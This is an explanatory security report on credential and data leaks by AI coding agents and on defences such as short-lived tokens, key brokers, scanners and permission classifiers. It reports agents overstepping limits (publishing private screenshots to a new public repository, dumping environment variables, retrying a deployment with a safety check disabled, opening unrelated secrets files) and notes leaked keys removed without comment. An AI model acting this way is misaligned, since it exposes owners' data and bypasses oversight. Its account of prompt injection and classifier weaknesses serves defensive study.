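Cherny also recommended secret scanning and "auto mode". Secret scanning would help but would miss some passwords, as Apiiro's test showed. In auto mode, software decides whether to approve most commands, so the developer saves fewer rules. Another reader pointed out that auto mode still asks about sensitive commands and can save those too. Cherny called this a "good catch", according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). Anthropic planned to try a basic secret scan inside Claude Code but gave no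 release date.

Users had reported this problem to Anthropic well before then. One filed a bug report on 11 August 2025, and a bot closed it the following January after 60 days without activity. Apiiro's researchers found three later reports of the same problem and no reply from Anthropic to any of the four.

### The same file in npm packages

The settings file can also leak when a developer publishes a package. npm builds the package from the contents of the project folder, so it publishes the approved commands along with the code unless the developer has excluded the ".claude" folder or listed which files to include.

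*Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, by the security company Lakera, reports a scan of about 46,500 new and updated packages. The settings file was in 428 of them, and 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials. The credentials included npm tokens for publishing packages, GitHub tokens, and one npm username and password.

TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes the 33 files as containing "live credentials", but Lakera's own post says only that they contained credentials and doesn't report testing them. Some of the credentials were logins for test accounts on a developer's own computer. Counting these logins may help explain why Lakera found credentials in almost 8% of the files, while Apiiro, which counted only passwords for public servers and keys in known formats, found them in about 1%.

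The npm tokens are especially serious because the Shai-Hulud worm spread using stolen npm tokens. Lakera also warns that marking a package version as outdated doesn't remove it from npm.

### Screenshots with nothing to revoke

Agents can leak information that no provider can revoke. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations and were in more than 900 repositories.

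The leaks began when developers changed the appearance of a program and asked coding agents to show reviewers what it looked like before and after. GitHub's tool for attaching images to a pull request works only in a web browser, while coding agents usually work through typed commands. Some agents got around this by putting screenshots in a public repository and linking to them.

Glow, which sells software for securing AI tools on employees' computers, reproduced this in a test. Its researchers asked Claude Code with the Opus 5 model to change the colour of a header in a private copy of Minesweeper and provide screenshots for review. The agent worked out that reviewers wouldn't see images stored in the private repository, so it created a public one. In the reasoning that Glow published, the agent considered how to make the screenshots visible to reviewers but didn't mention who else could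 see them.

*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees that published pictures of a billing screen containing a utility company's records. It also describes images from a financial firm that showed its treasury system and a withdrawal page for a named client. At a software company, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable instruction within a week. They then published over a thousand images and recordings, some showing features months from release.

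In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, where the company's security team was unlikely to look. Secret scanners wouldn't have helped much either, because they read only text.

Agents may not have been responsible for all 13,000 images. Developers at about a third of the organisations used gitshot, a small program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow says that agents found and used it at "several large organizations", but it is unclear how many people elsewhere chose it themselves.

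The owner can revoke a password that is readable in a screenshot. If the screenshot shows a customer's bill or an unreleased product, the company can only delete the image and ask others to delete their copies.

### Passwords in an agent's output

An agent can also expose credentials while trying to fix a problem. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which the agent couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. The article also describes a leak of production passwords and tokens for a personnel system after an assistant repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions.

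The agent probably needed only one or two settings, but listing every variable is a quick way to find them. It also puts any passwords in them into the transcript. Few people can read the transcript if it stays on the developer's computer. The leak is more serious if the agent runs on a shared build server or posts its output in a pull request, because the whole team or the public may see it.

Even a transcript that stays on the computer is another copy of the credential that malware can steal. GitGuardian says the November 2025 version of the Shai-Hulud worm did not search the folders where agents keep their memory. The company therefore thinks developers' machines hold more secrets than the worm collected.

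### Has anyone exploited these leaks?

None of these studies documents a theft committed with a credential that an agent had leaked. Apiiro doesn't say whether strangers used the secrets it found, and GitGuardian's tests of MCP keys show only that some worked. Glow found customer records in public but doesn't report that a criminal downloaded them. The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none took place, because outside researchers can't see the owners' logs.

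Some abuse is likely, because harvesters already take plain-text AWS keys from public GitHub within minutes, whether a person or an agent uploaded them. A database password alone is usually of little use to them, but a saved command often includes the server's address and the username too, which gives a stranger everything needed to log in. The files are also easy to find, because ironPeak, which reported the problem in February 2026, released a free program that searches GitHub for them and can limit its results to secrets it has verified.

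Leaks can fairly be called a common problem with coding agents, but the evidence doesn't show that they commonly cause lasting harm. GitGuardian's figures imply that Claude Code's commits leaked about 28,000 secrets in December 2025, many of which may never have worked. Public GitHub averaged about 2.4 million new secrets a month that year, so commits labelled as Claude Code's accounted for only around 1% of the total. Agents now write far more code, so that share could be much larger, and agents could leak many more secrets than they did in 2025 even if they are no more prone to leaking them than people are.

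## Can short-lived or hidden credentials make leaks harmless?

A leaked token is useless if it expires before anyone tries it, and an agent can't leak a key it has never seen. Designs based on these two ideas work well against a stranger who finds a credential in a public file days later, but much less well against an attacker whose code is already running on the machine.

### A token that lasts 15 minutes

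Suppose a developer releases a Python library through GitHub's automated build service. The traditional method is to create an upload token on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and save it in the repository's settings, where it may stay for years. With "trusted publishing", the build job proves its identity at each release and gets a new token:

1. The developer tells PyPI once which repository may publish the library, and which workflow file (the script that runs the release).
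2. When a release starts, the build job asks GitHub for an identity token, a signed statement that names the repository and the workflow.
3. The job sends this statement to PyPI. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and looks for projects that trust the workflow, as PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains.
4. PyPI returns an upload token that works only for those projects and expires after 15 minutes.
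5. The job uploads the new version.

Nobody has to store a PyPI token, so there is none for a developer to paste into a chat or an agent to commit. The general name for this approach is workload identity. The large cloud providers accept similar signed statements, so a build job can get temporary cloud credentials without a saved key.

### The exposure window in numbers

Let L be a credential's full lifetime and d the time between the leak and the first attempt to use it. If the leak is equally likely to happen at any moment of that lifetime, the chance that the credential still works for the finder is

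1 − d/L

as long as d is shorter than L. If it does work, the finder has (L − d)/2 left on average. Take d as six minutes, the earliest use in Codatus's experiment on GitHub. A 15-minute token then works only if it leaked in its first nine minutes, which is a chance of 9 in 15.

| Credential | Chance it works after 6 minutes | Average time left if it does | Chance it works after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
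| Key that never expires | 100% | No limit | 100% |
| 7-day token | 99.9% | 3.5 days | 86% |
| 12-hour token | 99.2% | 5 hours 57 minutes | 0% |
| 15-minute token | 60% | 4.5 minutes | 0% |

The calculation assumes that nobody revokes the credential, that the provider rejects it the moment it expires, and that the finder can't use it to get another.

A 12-hour token is almost as likely as a permanent key to work when a fast harvester tries it, and six hours is plenty of time to copy a database. But the token expires even if nobody notices the leak, which matters a great deal when so many owners never revoke leaked keys. A 15-minute token expires in less time than some Google API keys took to stop working after Leon deleted them.

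The least realistic assumption is that an attacker obtains the token at a random moment. If a build job prints its token in a log, the token may have expired before anyone opens the log. Malware inside the job can take the token as soon as PyPI issues it, and then has nearly the full 15 minutes to use it.

### When minutes are enough

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. They used the project's own trusted publishing arrangement on npm, according to *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the Debian operating system's public list of security flaws. A badly configured job ran code from an outsider's pull request, which let the attackers plant files in a cache shared with more trusted jobs. Their code then read the identity token from the build machine's memory.

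The TanStack attack showed that GitHub had overstated the security of npm trusted publishing at its launch, when *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said its credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". PyPI has its own version of trusted publishing, and its *Security model and considerations* warns that an attacker who intercepts an identity token can keep generating upload tokens until the identity token expires.

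In June 2026, GitHub changed its defaults so that commonly exploited types of job no longer fetch an outsider's code, and stopped less trusted jobs from altering the shared cache. These changes address the first two steps of the TanStack attack, but they don't stop malicious code in a release job from reading that job's memory.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. Attackers had published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers, about 3% of the 4,229 malicious versions it counted. The TanStack attack could account for most of the 119. The small share is weak evidence that trusted publishing is safer, because npm offered it for only the last 14 months of that period and many packages still don't use it.

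### The credentials that remain

Trusted publishing moves trust from a stored token to the build service, so the developer's GitHub account and repository need at least as much protection as the token did. By default, anyone who can commit freely to the repository can change the release workflow. PyPI also points out that removing a former colleague from a project doesn't remove the trusted publishers that person registered.

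Mistakes in the registry can also expose trusted publishing to attack. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one such flaw, drawing on the security company Bloom. In the same month, npm began to cancel any trusted publishing configuration that does not complete a release within 48 hours of its creation (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*).

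A project can also adopt short-lived tokens but leave an old long-lived one working. Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests, had set up trusted publishing, which uses short-lived tokens, for its main branch, but its release job still supplied a long-lived npm token. The security company Huntress told SecurityWeek that npm uses the long-lived token when it receives both. The short-lived tokens therefore gave no protection when attackers published two malicious versions on 31 March 2026.

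It is unclear how much that token mattered. According to the project's own account, which Solar Designer (2026) quotes in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, the attacker got into the lead maintainer's computer after an elaborate deception involving a fake Slack workspace. An attacker with that much access may have had other ways to publish.

The 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision, is a clearer example. Santos-Grueiro notes that two malicious versions came through the project's own build workflow. The attackers published two later ones with an API token that nobody had revoked.

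Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents involving stolen credentials. In six, the attacker had only a publishing token. In the other six, the attacker had the maintainer's whole account, so a short-lived publishing token would not have been enough.

### A broker that adds the key

Many providers issue only keys that last until somebody deletes them. A broker can hide such a key from the agent that uses it. The broker is a program outside the agent's environment that adds the real key to outgoing requests.

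Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker for coding agents that run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Suppose a developer wants an agent to use a paid AI service:

1. The developer saves the service's key in the computer's own password store, outside the sandbox.
2. Docker gives the sandbox a placeholder where the key would normally be.
3. The agent sends a request to the AI service with the placeholder attached.
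4. A proxy (a program that relays network traffic) intercepts the request outside the sandbox. It checks which service the request is for and replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. The service checks the key and answers as usual.

If the agent prints all its environment variables while looking for a missing setting, it exposes only the placeholder. The same is true if it saves the command it ran to a file and later uploads that file.

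But the broker adds the key to any request that fits its rules, including one an attacker has tricked the agent into making. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. If the broker holds a GitHub token with wide access, those instructions could lead the agent to delete a branch or publish private code, even though the token never leaks.

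A broker can reduce this risk by checking what each request does. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent's Git program has only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch, then attaches the real GitHub token, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. An attacker who has manipulated the agent also loses access when the session ends, whereas a stolen key would keep working.

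Anthropic first ran the model's code for its hosted agents in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company considered giving the agent narrower tokens, but thought this relied on guesses about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. Anthropic instead moved the tokens to a vault that the agent's code can't reach. The vault now holds many credentials, so a break-in there would be worse than the theft of one agent's key.

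### What coding agents' documentation recommends

OpenAI tells developers who run its Codex agent in their own environments to keep other companies' credentials outside those environments and to use a broker where possible. One key stays inside, where the agent's code can read it, but it can only connect environments to OpenAI's service. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* also suggests a proxy that adds keys to requests for high-security systems. Docker's sandboxes let developers log in to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Droid without the login token entering the sandbox. An optional setting sends the real token inside, which Docker says weakens the isolation.

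A developer who runs Claude Code directly on a laptop gets less protection by default. Claude Code's optional sandbox limits where commands can write and which websites they can contact, but according to Anthropic, as of May 2026 those commands could read almost the whole computer unless the developer blocked particular folders. If the sandbox failed to start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran the commands without it.

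*Claude Code Sandboxing*, an unofficial guide, points out that the readable files include the usual locations of SSH and AWS keys. The guide describes a newer setting that blocks access to credentials or replaces them with placeholders, but the developer has to configure it. Anthropic gives sample rules that stop Claude from reading a project's ".env" files, where developers often keep keys, and its "secrets" folder. Developers can also have a script generate temporary keys for Claude Code.

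The sandbox's network limits can't prevent every leak. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com creates a way to send data out. Most developers who use a coding agent need it to reach GitHub, where agents have published many credentials.

### Narrowing what a leaked key can do

If an owner can neither shorten a key's life nor hide it, the remaining option is to reduce its scope. Suppose a company publishes an npm package from a build service that trusted publishing doesn't support. In September 2026, npm introduced a token for this case, which GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes:

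1. A maintainer creates a "stage only" token for that one package and gives it to the build service.
2. The build service uses the token to submit a new version, which npm holds back.
3. npm scans the version for malware. Maintainers can't approve it until the scan is complete, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).
4. A maintainer reviews the version and releases it with a second login step.

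A thief who finds the token can submit a malicious version but can't release it without the maintainer's approval. The token still allows other changes, such as marking good versions as outdated or moving the "latest" label, which sets the version npm installs by default. A thief could move that label to an old version with a known flaw.

Restricting a key to approved network addresses, as Stripe allows, prevents its use by a stranger who copies it from GitHub, but not by an attacker who has access to an approved server. The restriction is also impractical for a laptop whose address changes every day.

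A spending limit caps the bill. If a company gives a test program an AI key with a hard limit of $50 a month, a thief can waste at most $50 a month, though the program will stop working once it reaches the limit, until the limit resets. The limit doesn't protect data, since a thief can copy valuable files for a few cents. Some cloud "budgets" only send a warning, so owners should check that the limit is a hard one.

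### Shorter limits on npm tokens and web certificates

Before October 2025, developers could create npm publishing tokens that never expired. That month, npm limited new ones to 90 days and cut the default from 30 days to seven. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) says it did so because attackers often exploit long-lived tokens. npm then shortened the lifetimes of existing tokens so that none with publishing rights would last past 3 February 2026, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025). On 9 December 2025, it revoked its older "classic" tokens. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) explains that developers who publish from their own computers now log in for two hours at a time.

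A 90-day limit is of little use if a thief can create a new token before the old one expires. Until July 2026, this was possible with npm tokens that skip the second login step. GitHub announced in *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) that these tokens could no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change who may publish. npm also plans to stop them from publishing directly, with a target date of January 2027.

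Some maintainers had to keep a long-lived token because trusted publishing didn't cover everything they did. Until 30 September 2026, for example, they needed one to move the "latest" label after a release, according to GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026).

The maximum lifetime of web certificates is also getting shorter. It was 398 days until March 2026, when it fell to 200 under a schedule that the CA/Browser Forum adopted in April 2025. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. If a website's private key leaks at a random moment, its certificate has half its life left on average. For certificates issued for the maximum term, that average will drop from 199 days to about 24.

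Expiry already ends many exposures that owners ignore. For example, more than half of the certificates that GitGuardian and Google found whose private keys had leaked expired within months. But a shorter certificate lifetime helps only if the owner creates a new private key at each renewal. If the owner reuses the leaked key, a thief can use it with the new certificate, which the website sends to every visitor.

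### Adoption and results

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023. The share of files uploaded this way rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025), so most uploads still relied on some other kind of login. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing by the end of 2025.

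By April 2026, npm's trusted publishing supported the build services used by a large majority of publishers, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026), but that doesn't show how many had switched. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, about 51% of popular packages and 26% of randomly chosen ones had signed records showing which build workflow produced them. These figures give only a rough idea of adoption, because a package can have such a record and still be published with a long-lived token.

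No published study seems to measure whether any of these designs has reduced leaks or abuse. GitHub's review of its 2026 changes explains which attack techniques each one should block, but gives no before-and-after figures. Large npm attacks, including further waves of the Shai-Hulud worm, continued after the 90-day limit took effect, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the limit. A useful study would follow similar projects before and after they switched to one of these designs, and count the credentials they leaked and the malicious releases that resulted.

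In *Publishing securely on npm*, the OpenJS Foundation, a non-profit that supports major JavaScript projects, advises maintainers of security-sensitive packages to put off trusted publishing until its controls mature. For small or critical projects, it prefers that a maintainer publish from their own computer with a second login step, then log out and cancel the login token. This keeps a person involved in every release, but it depends on that person's computer being secure, and the axios attacker broke into a maintainer's computer.

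Maintainers can now combine the two approaches by allowing a trusted publisher only to submit releases for approval. An attacker who took over the build job, as in the TanStack case, would still need a maintainer to approve the malicious version.

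## When should a coding agent stop and ask, and what should it do after a leak?

A coding agent should stop and ask when a check finds a credential in data that is about to leave the developer's computer, or when the data is going somewhere the developer has not named. Asking before every upload adds little safety, because people approve nearly everything. After a leak, the agent should tell the owner at once and get the credential revoked.

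### Why undo does not cover a leak

Many agents can undo their own work. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the developer's prompts, and the developer can return to any of the latest 100, according to Anthropic. But a checkpoint restores only what the agent changed with its own file-editing tools, so it doesn't reverse shell commands such as "git push". According to the documentation for Kiro, AWS's coding agent, its checkpoints last for one session and leave out files outside the working folder.

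Suppose an agent writes a payment key into a settings file, commits the file, and pushes it to a public GitHub repository. The developer then restores the last checkpoint. The file on the laptop no longer contains the key, but GitHub still has the commit, and strangers may have copied the key. If the developer rewinds the conversation too, the agent no longer has the messages about the push, so it may not mention the leak again.

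An agent's steps can therefore be sorted by whether they send data anywhere.

| Step | Who could receive a credential | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file, commit locally | Nobody new | Go ahead, but scan each commit |
| Open a file of credentials | The AI company that runs the model | Block the file |
| Push to the project's usual repository | Everyone who can read it | Scan, and ask if the scan finds something |
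| Post a comment, send a message, publish a package | Its readers or users | Scan, and ask if the destination is new |
| Create a public repository, or make a private one public | Anyone | Always ask |

A local commit is safe only until the next push uploads it. An agent also needs permission for some local steps that expose nothing, such as deleting files that nobody has backed up.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second AI model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions, divides actions in a similar way. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because developers can review them later in Git, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Ordinary pushes to the current repository are allowed, but Anthropic lists many outgoing steps that the classifier blocks by default, including pushing secrets to a public repository, redirecting pushes to a new address,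 and opening a pull request on somebody else's project without being told to.

### Why asking before every push works badly

GitGuardian found about 13 secrets per 1,000 commits that Claude Code helped to write in December 2025. If each secret is in a separate commit and each commit is a separate push, a reviewer would have reason to refuse about one push in 77. The chance of at least one leak in 50 pushes would be

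1 − (1 − 0.013)^50 ≈ 48%

if the leaks are independent. Both figures are rough. One commit can contain several secrets, which would mean fewer bad pushes, while one push can carry several commits, which would make each push riskier. Leaks also cluster in careless projects, so most developers' chance is probably below 48% and a few developers' chance is far above it. Finally, GitGuardian counts secrets in commits that are already public. A reviewer who saw every push before GitHub's own checks would have more to refuse.

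A reviewer who has to approve 76 harmless requests for each bad one is likely to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve almost 99% of the pushes in the example above.

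The same article reports better evidence from an experiment. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding human review to the classifier would have made little difference.

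Applying these rates to the 50 pushes gives a sense of scale:

| Who reviews each push | Share of leaks caught | Chance of at least one leak in 50 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 48% |
| A person, at the testers' average | 13.6% | 43% |
| The classifier | 89% | 7% |

Both reviewers would probably do worse with real leaks. The experiment's commands were visibly dangerous, but a request to run "git push" doesn't show the password on line 212 of a settings file. The testers had no data of their own at risk, though, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was making auto mode the default. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

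Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic says 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Choosing "don't ask again" can save a password in the settings file. UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 of these files on public GitHub and found that 19.7% let the agent run any "git push" without asking. People who publish such files may be less careful than other users.

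Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. Many of those rejections are probably about design rather than danger, but they suggest that people read a request when it is rare and gives them something to judge.

### Asking only when a check finds something

The alternative is to let software inspect every upload and involve the developer only when it finds a problem. The first check can be a pre-commit scanner, which runs on the developer's computer and rejects commits that seem to contain a credential. The agent can then remove the credential before anyone else can copy it from the repository.

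Scanners miss many keys. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested three scanners on artificial keys of ten types. Gitleaks found 80% to 90% of them, depending on how Mishra built the test, and TruffleHog found 60%. With only ten types, the differences were not statistically significant. Gitleaks accepts only certain characters directly after a key, and it missed most types completely when a different character followed. The third scanner, which Mishra wrote, found nearly all keys in ordinary positions but only 52% of those that ended in a hyphen.

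Scanners have also had mixed results on real material. Gitleaks and TruffleHog together missed 19% of the Claude Code settings files in which Apiiro had found secrets. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), the best scanner of static files found 71 of 194 credentials (37%) exposed by running web applications. That result is weak evidence of how well scanners check commits, but it is a warning for agents that publish websites. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that existing detectors don't cover credentials that a program prints for the agent to read or that someone has written into the agent's plain-language instructions.

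An agent can also skip a local check, since Git has an option to commit without running it. Anthropic describes a case where a deployment failed a safety check and the agent tried again with a setting that turned the check off. A check on the server is harder to avoid.

GitHub's push protection is such a check. At launch, it covered more than 100 types of token and looked only for patterns that seldom cause false alarms (GitHub, 2022), so it misses most ordinary passwords. New companies' keys can also get through until GitHub adds their format. GitGuardian attributes the 113,000 new keys it found for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025 to this delay.

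A developer can override a block by marking the string as a false alarm, a test value or something to fix later. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* warns that a real secret still has to be replaced after an override. GitHub shows each organisation how often its members override blocks, but doesn't seem to publish an overall rate. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022), a case study of developers at one company, found that false alarms only partly explain overrides. An agent should never override a block itself, because if it mistakes a real key for a test value, it will publish the key.

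Blocking files keeps some credentials away from the agent. A developer can block Claude Code from opening the project's ".env" file, though UpGuard found that only 1.1% of the published settings files blocked anything. Anthropic explains that such a rule covers the agent's file tools and familiar commands that name the file, but not a search of the whole folder or a script that opens the file itself. By the same logic, it wouldn't stop "git add .", which adds every file that Git isn't ignoring to the next commit. Only a sandbox that the operating system enforces can stop every program the agent runs from opening the file.

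Auto mode's classifier has a different weakness because it normally receives the developer's messages and the agent's commands, but not their results. If a password was in a file before the session began, the classifier may get only the command that pushes the file. Anthropic also says the classifier treats a repository as private unless the name, the address or something in the conversation shows otherwise. Using a scanner to check the contents and a classifier to check the destination would cover more cases than either check alone.

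A developer who wants to approve every push can still add a rule for commands that start with "git push", but it misses variants such as "git -C folder push". Anthropic recommends using a small program that reads the whole command instead.

When a check finds a credential, the agent's request to the developer should include the file and line, the credential with most of its characters hidden, and who will be able to read it, so that the developer has a specific question to answer. An agent should also ask before using any new public destination, even if the scan finds nothing. In Glow's screenshot test, asking would have given the developer a chance to stop the agent.

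### What the agent should do after a leak

The advice in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) is to stop the task, revoke or replace the credential before doing anything else, save the evidence, find out where the credential went, and only then remove the copies. An agent usually lacks the power to revoke, so its version looks slightly different:

1. **Stop.** The agent makes no more pushes and doesn't try to tidy up.
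2. **Tell the owner.** It reports what leaked, where and when, and whether the credential is still valid, if it knows. If the developer who started the task doesn't control the credential, the agent should say who might.
3. **Get the credential revoked.** It asks the owner to do this, with a link to the right page, or does it itself if the owner has already authorised that.
4. **Leave the evidence in place.** It keeps the commit, the logs and the transcript, so that the owner can work out who might have seen the credential.
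5. **Clean up when the owner agrees.** It then removes the visible copies and helps to fix whatever allowed the leak.

A good report might read: "At 14:05 I pushed the live Stripe key ending in 4Qx7 to the public repository shop-site, in settings.json. It is still there. Please revoke the key now. I have stopped work." The report gives only the key's last few characters because including the full key would leak it again. It should go where the owner will see it quickly, not in the last line of a long summary.

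The transcript may contain the credential, so the owner should restrict who can read it. They should also save a copy soon, because Anthropic says Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days by default. Auto mode blocks the agent from editing its own transcripts.

After a leak, the worst thing a coding agent can do is rewrite the repository's history without telling the owner. The key is still unsafe, but the owner has lost the most obvious sign that it needs revoking, so it may stay valid for years. If the agent had done nothing, strangers could still find the key, but so could a colleague or researcher who would warn the owner. Rewriting the history can still be useful once the owner knows about the leak.

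Auto mode blocks force pushes by default, and also blocks the agent from amending a commit it has already pushed. These rules mainly protect other people's work, but they also make it harder to hide a leak. They don't stop the agent from removing the key in a new commit without mentioning it. Most of the secrets that Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala found in agents' pull requests were later removed without comment, although the count doesn't show whether agents or people did this.

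### Has anyone tested this?

There seems to be no published test of what coding agents do after they expose a secret. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and found no benchmark that measures leaks under realistic conditions, let alone the response to them.

The closest test is in *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026), where three Claude models had to replace a key that somebody else had leaked in a simulated cloud. Before revoking the old key, they had to check each program that used it, without printing the new key or opening other services' secrets. In 11 of 24 runs, the agent opened another service's secrets file, each time by searching the whole repository for the leaked key.

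Ghosh then added a paragraph that repeated the rule at that step and explained that filtering the search results didn't make the search acceptable. The agents didn't break the rule in any of 24 further runs. This was one task with few runs, but the mistake is easy to understand because finding every program that uses a key is a normal part of replacing it. An agent that searches too widely can copy more secrets into its transcript while repairing the first leak.

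The test doesn't show whether an agent would admit to its own leak. To find out, researchers could let an agent push a harmless planted key, allow it to discover the mistake, and record whether it tells the owner or quietly removes the key.

### Should an agent revoke a credential on its own authority?

The argument for letting an agent revoke credentials is speed. Strangers can try an AWS key from public GitHub within minutes. If a key leaks at 2 a.m. while an agent is working unsupervised, the agent could revoke it in seconds. If the agent instead messages the owner, who reads the message at 7:30, a thief could have more than five hours to use the key.

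But revoking a checkout key at 2 a.m. could stop a shop from taking payments until morning. The agent may not know what depends on the key, and it may revoke the wrong one. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to somebody else.

To revoke keys itself, the agent would also need broader permissions. An account that can revoke any of a company's keys can cause a company-wide outage, and on many systems it can also create keys. An attacker could use prompt injection to misuse those permissions even if nothing had leaked. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from changing the contents of a company's secret store.

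GitHub tokens are a partial exception because anyone who has one can get GitHub to revoke it. The agent would need no extra permission to do this, but revocation is permanent and could still break a program that uses the token.

Deactivation is a good compromise for keys that the provider can switch back on, such as AWS access keys, because a person can reverse a mistake in seconds. The agent doesn't need administrator rights to deactivate a key. A small program outside its environment could accept a request to deactivate one of a few listed keys, alert the owner, and refuse all other requests.

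The owner should decide in advance which keys the agent may revoke on its own. Test environment keys and administrator keys that no live service uses are easy to include. If a key keeps a checkout or a hospital system running, the agent should call the engineer on duty instead. If the owner hasn't decided, the agent should urgently ask for revocation, and keep asking through every channel it is allowed to use, but not revoke the key itself.
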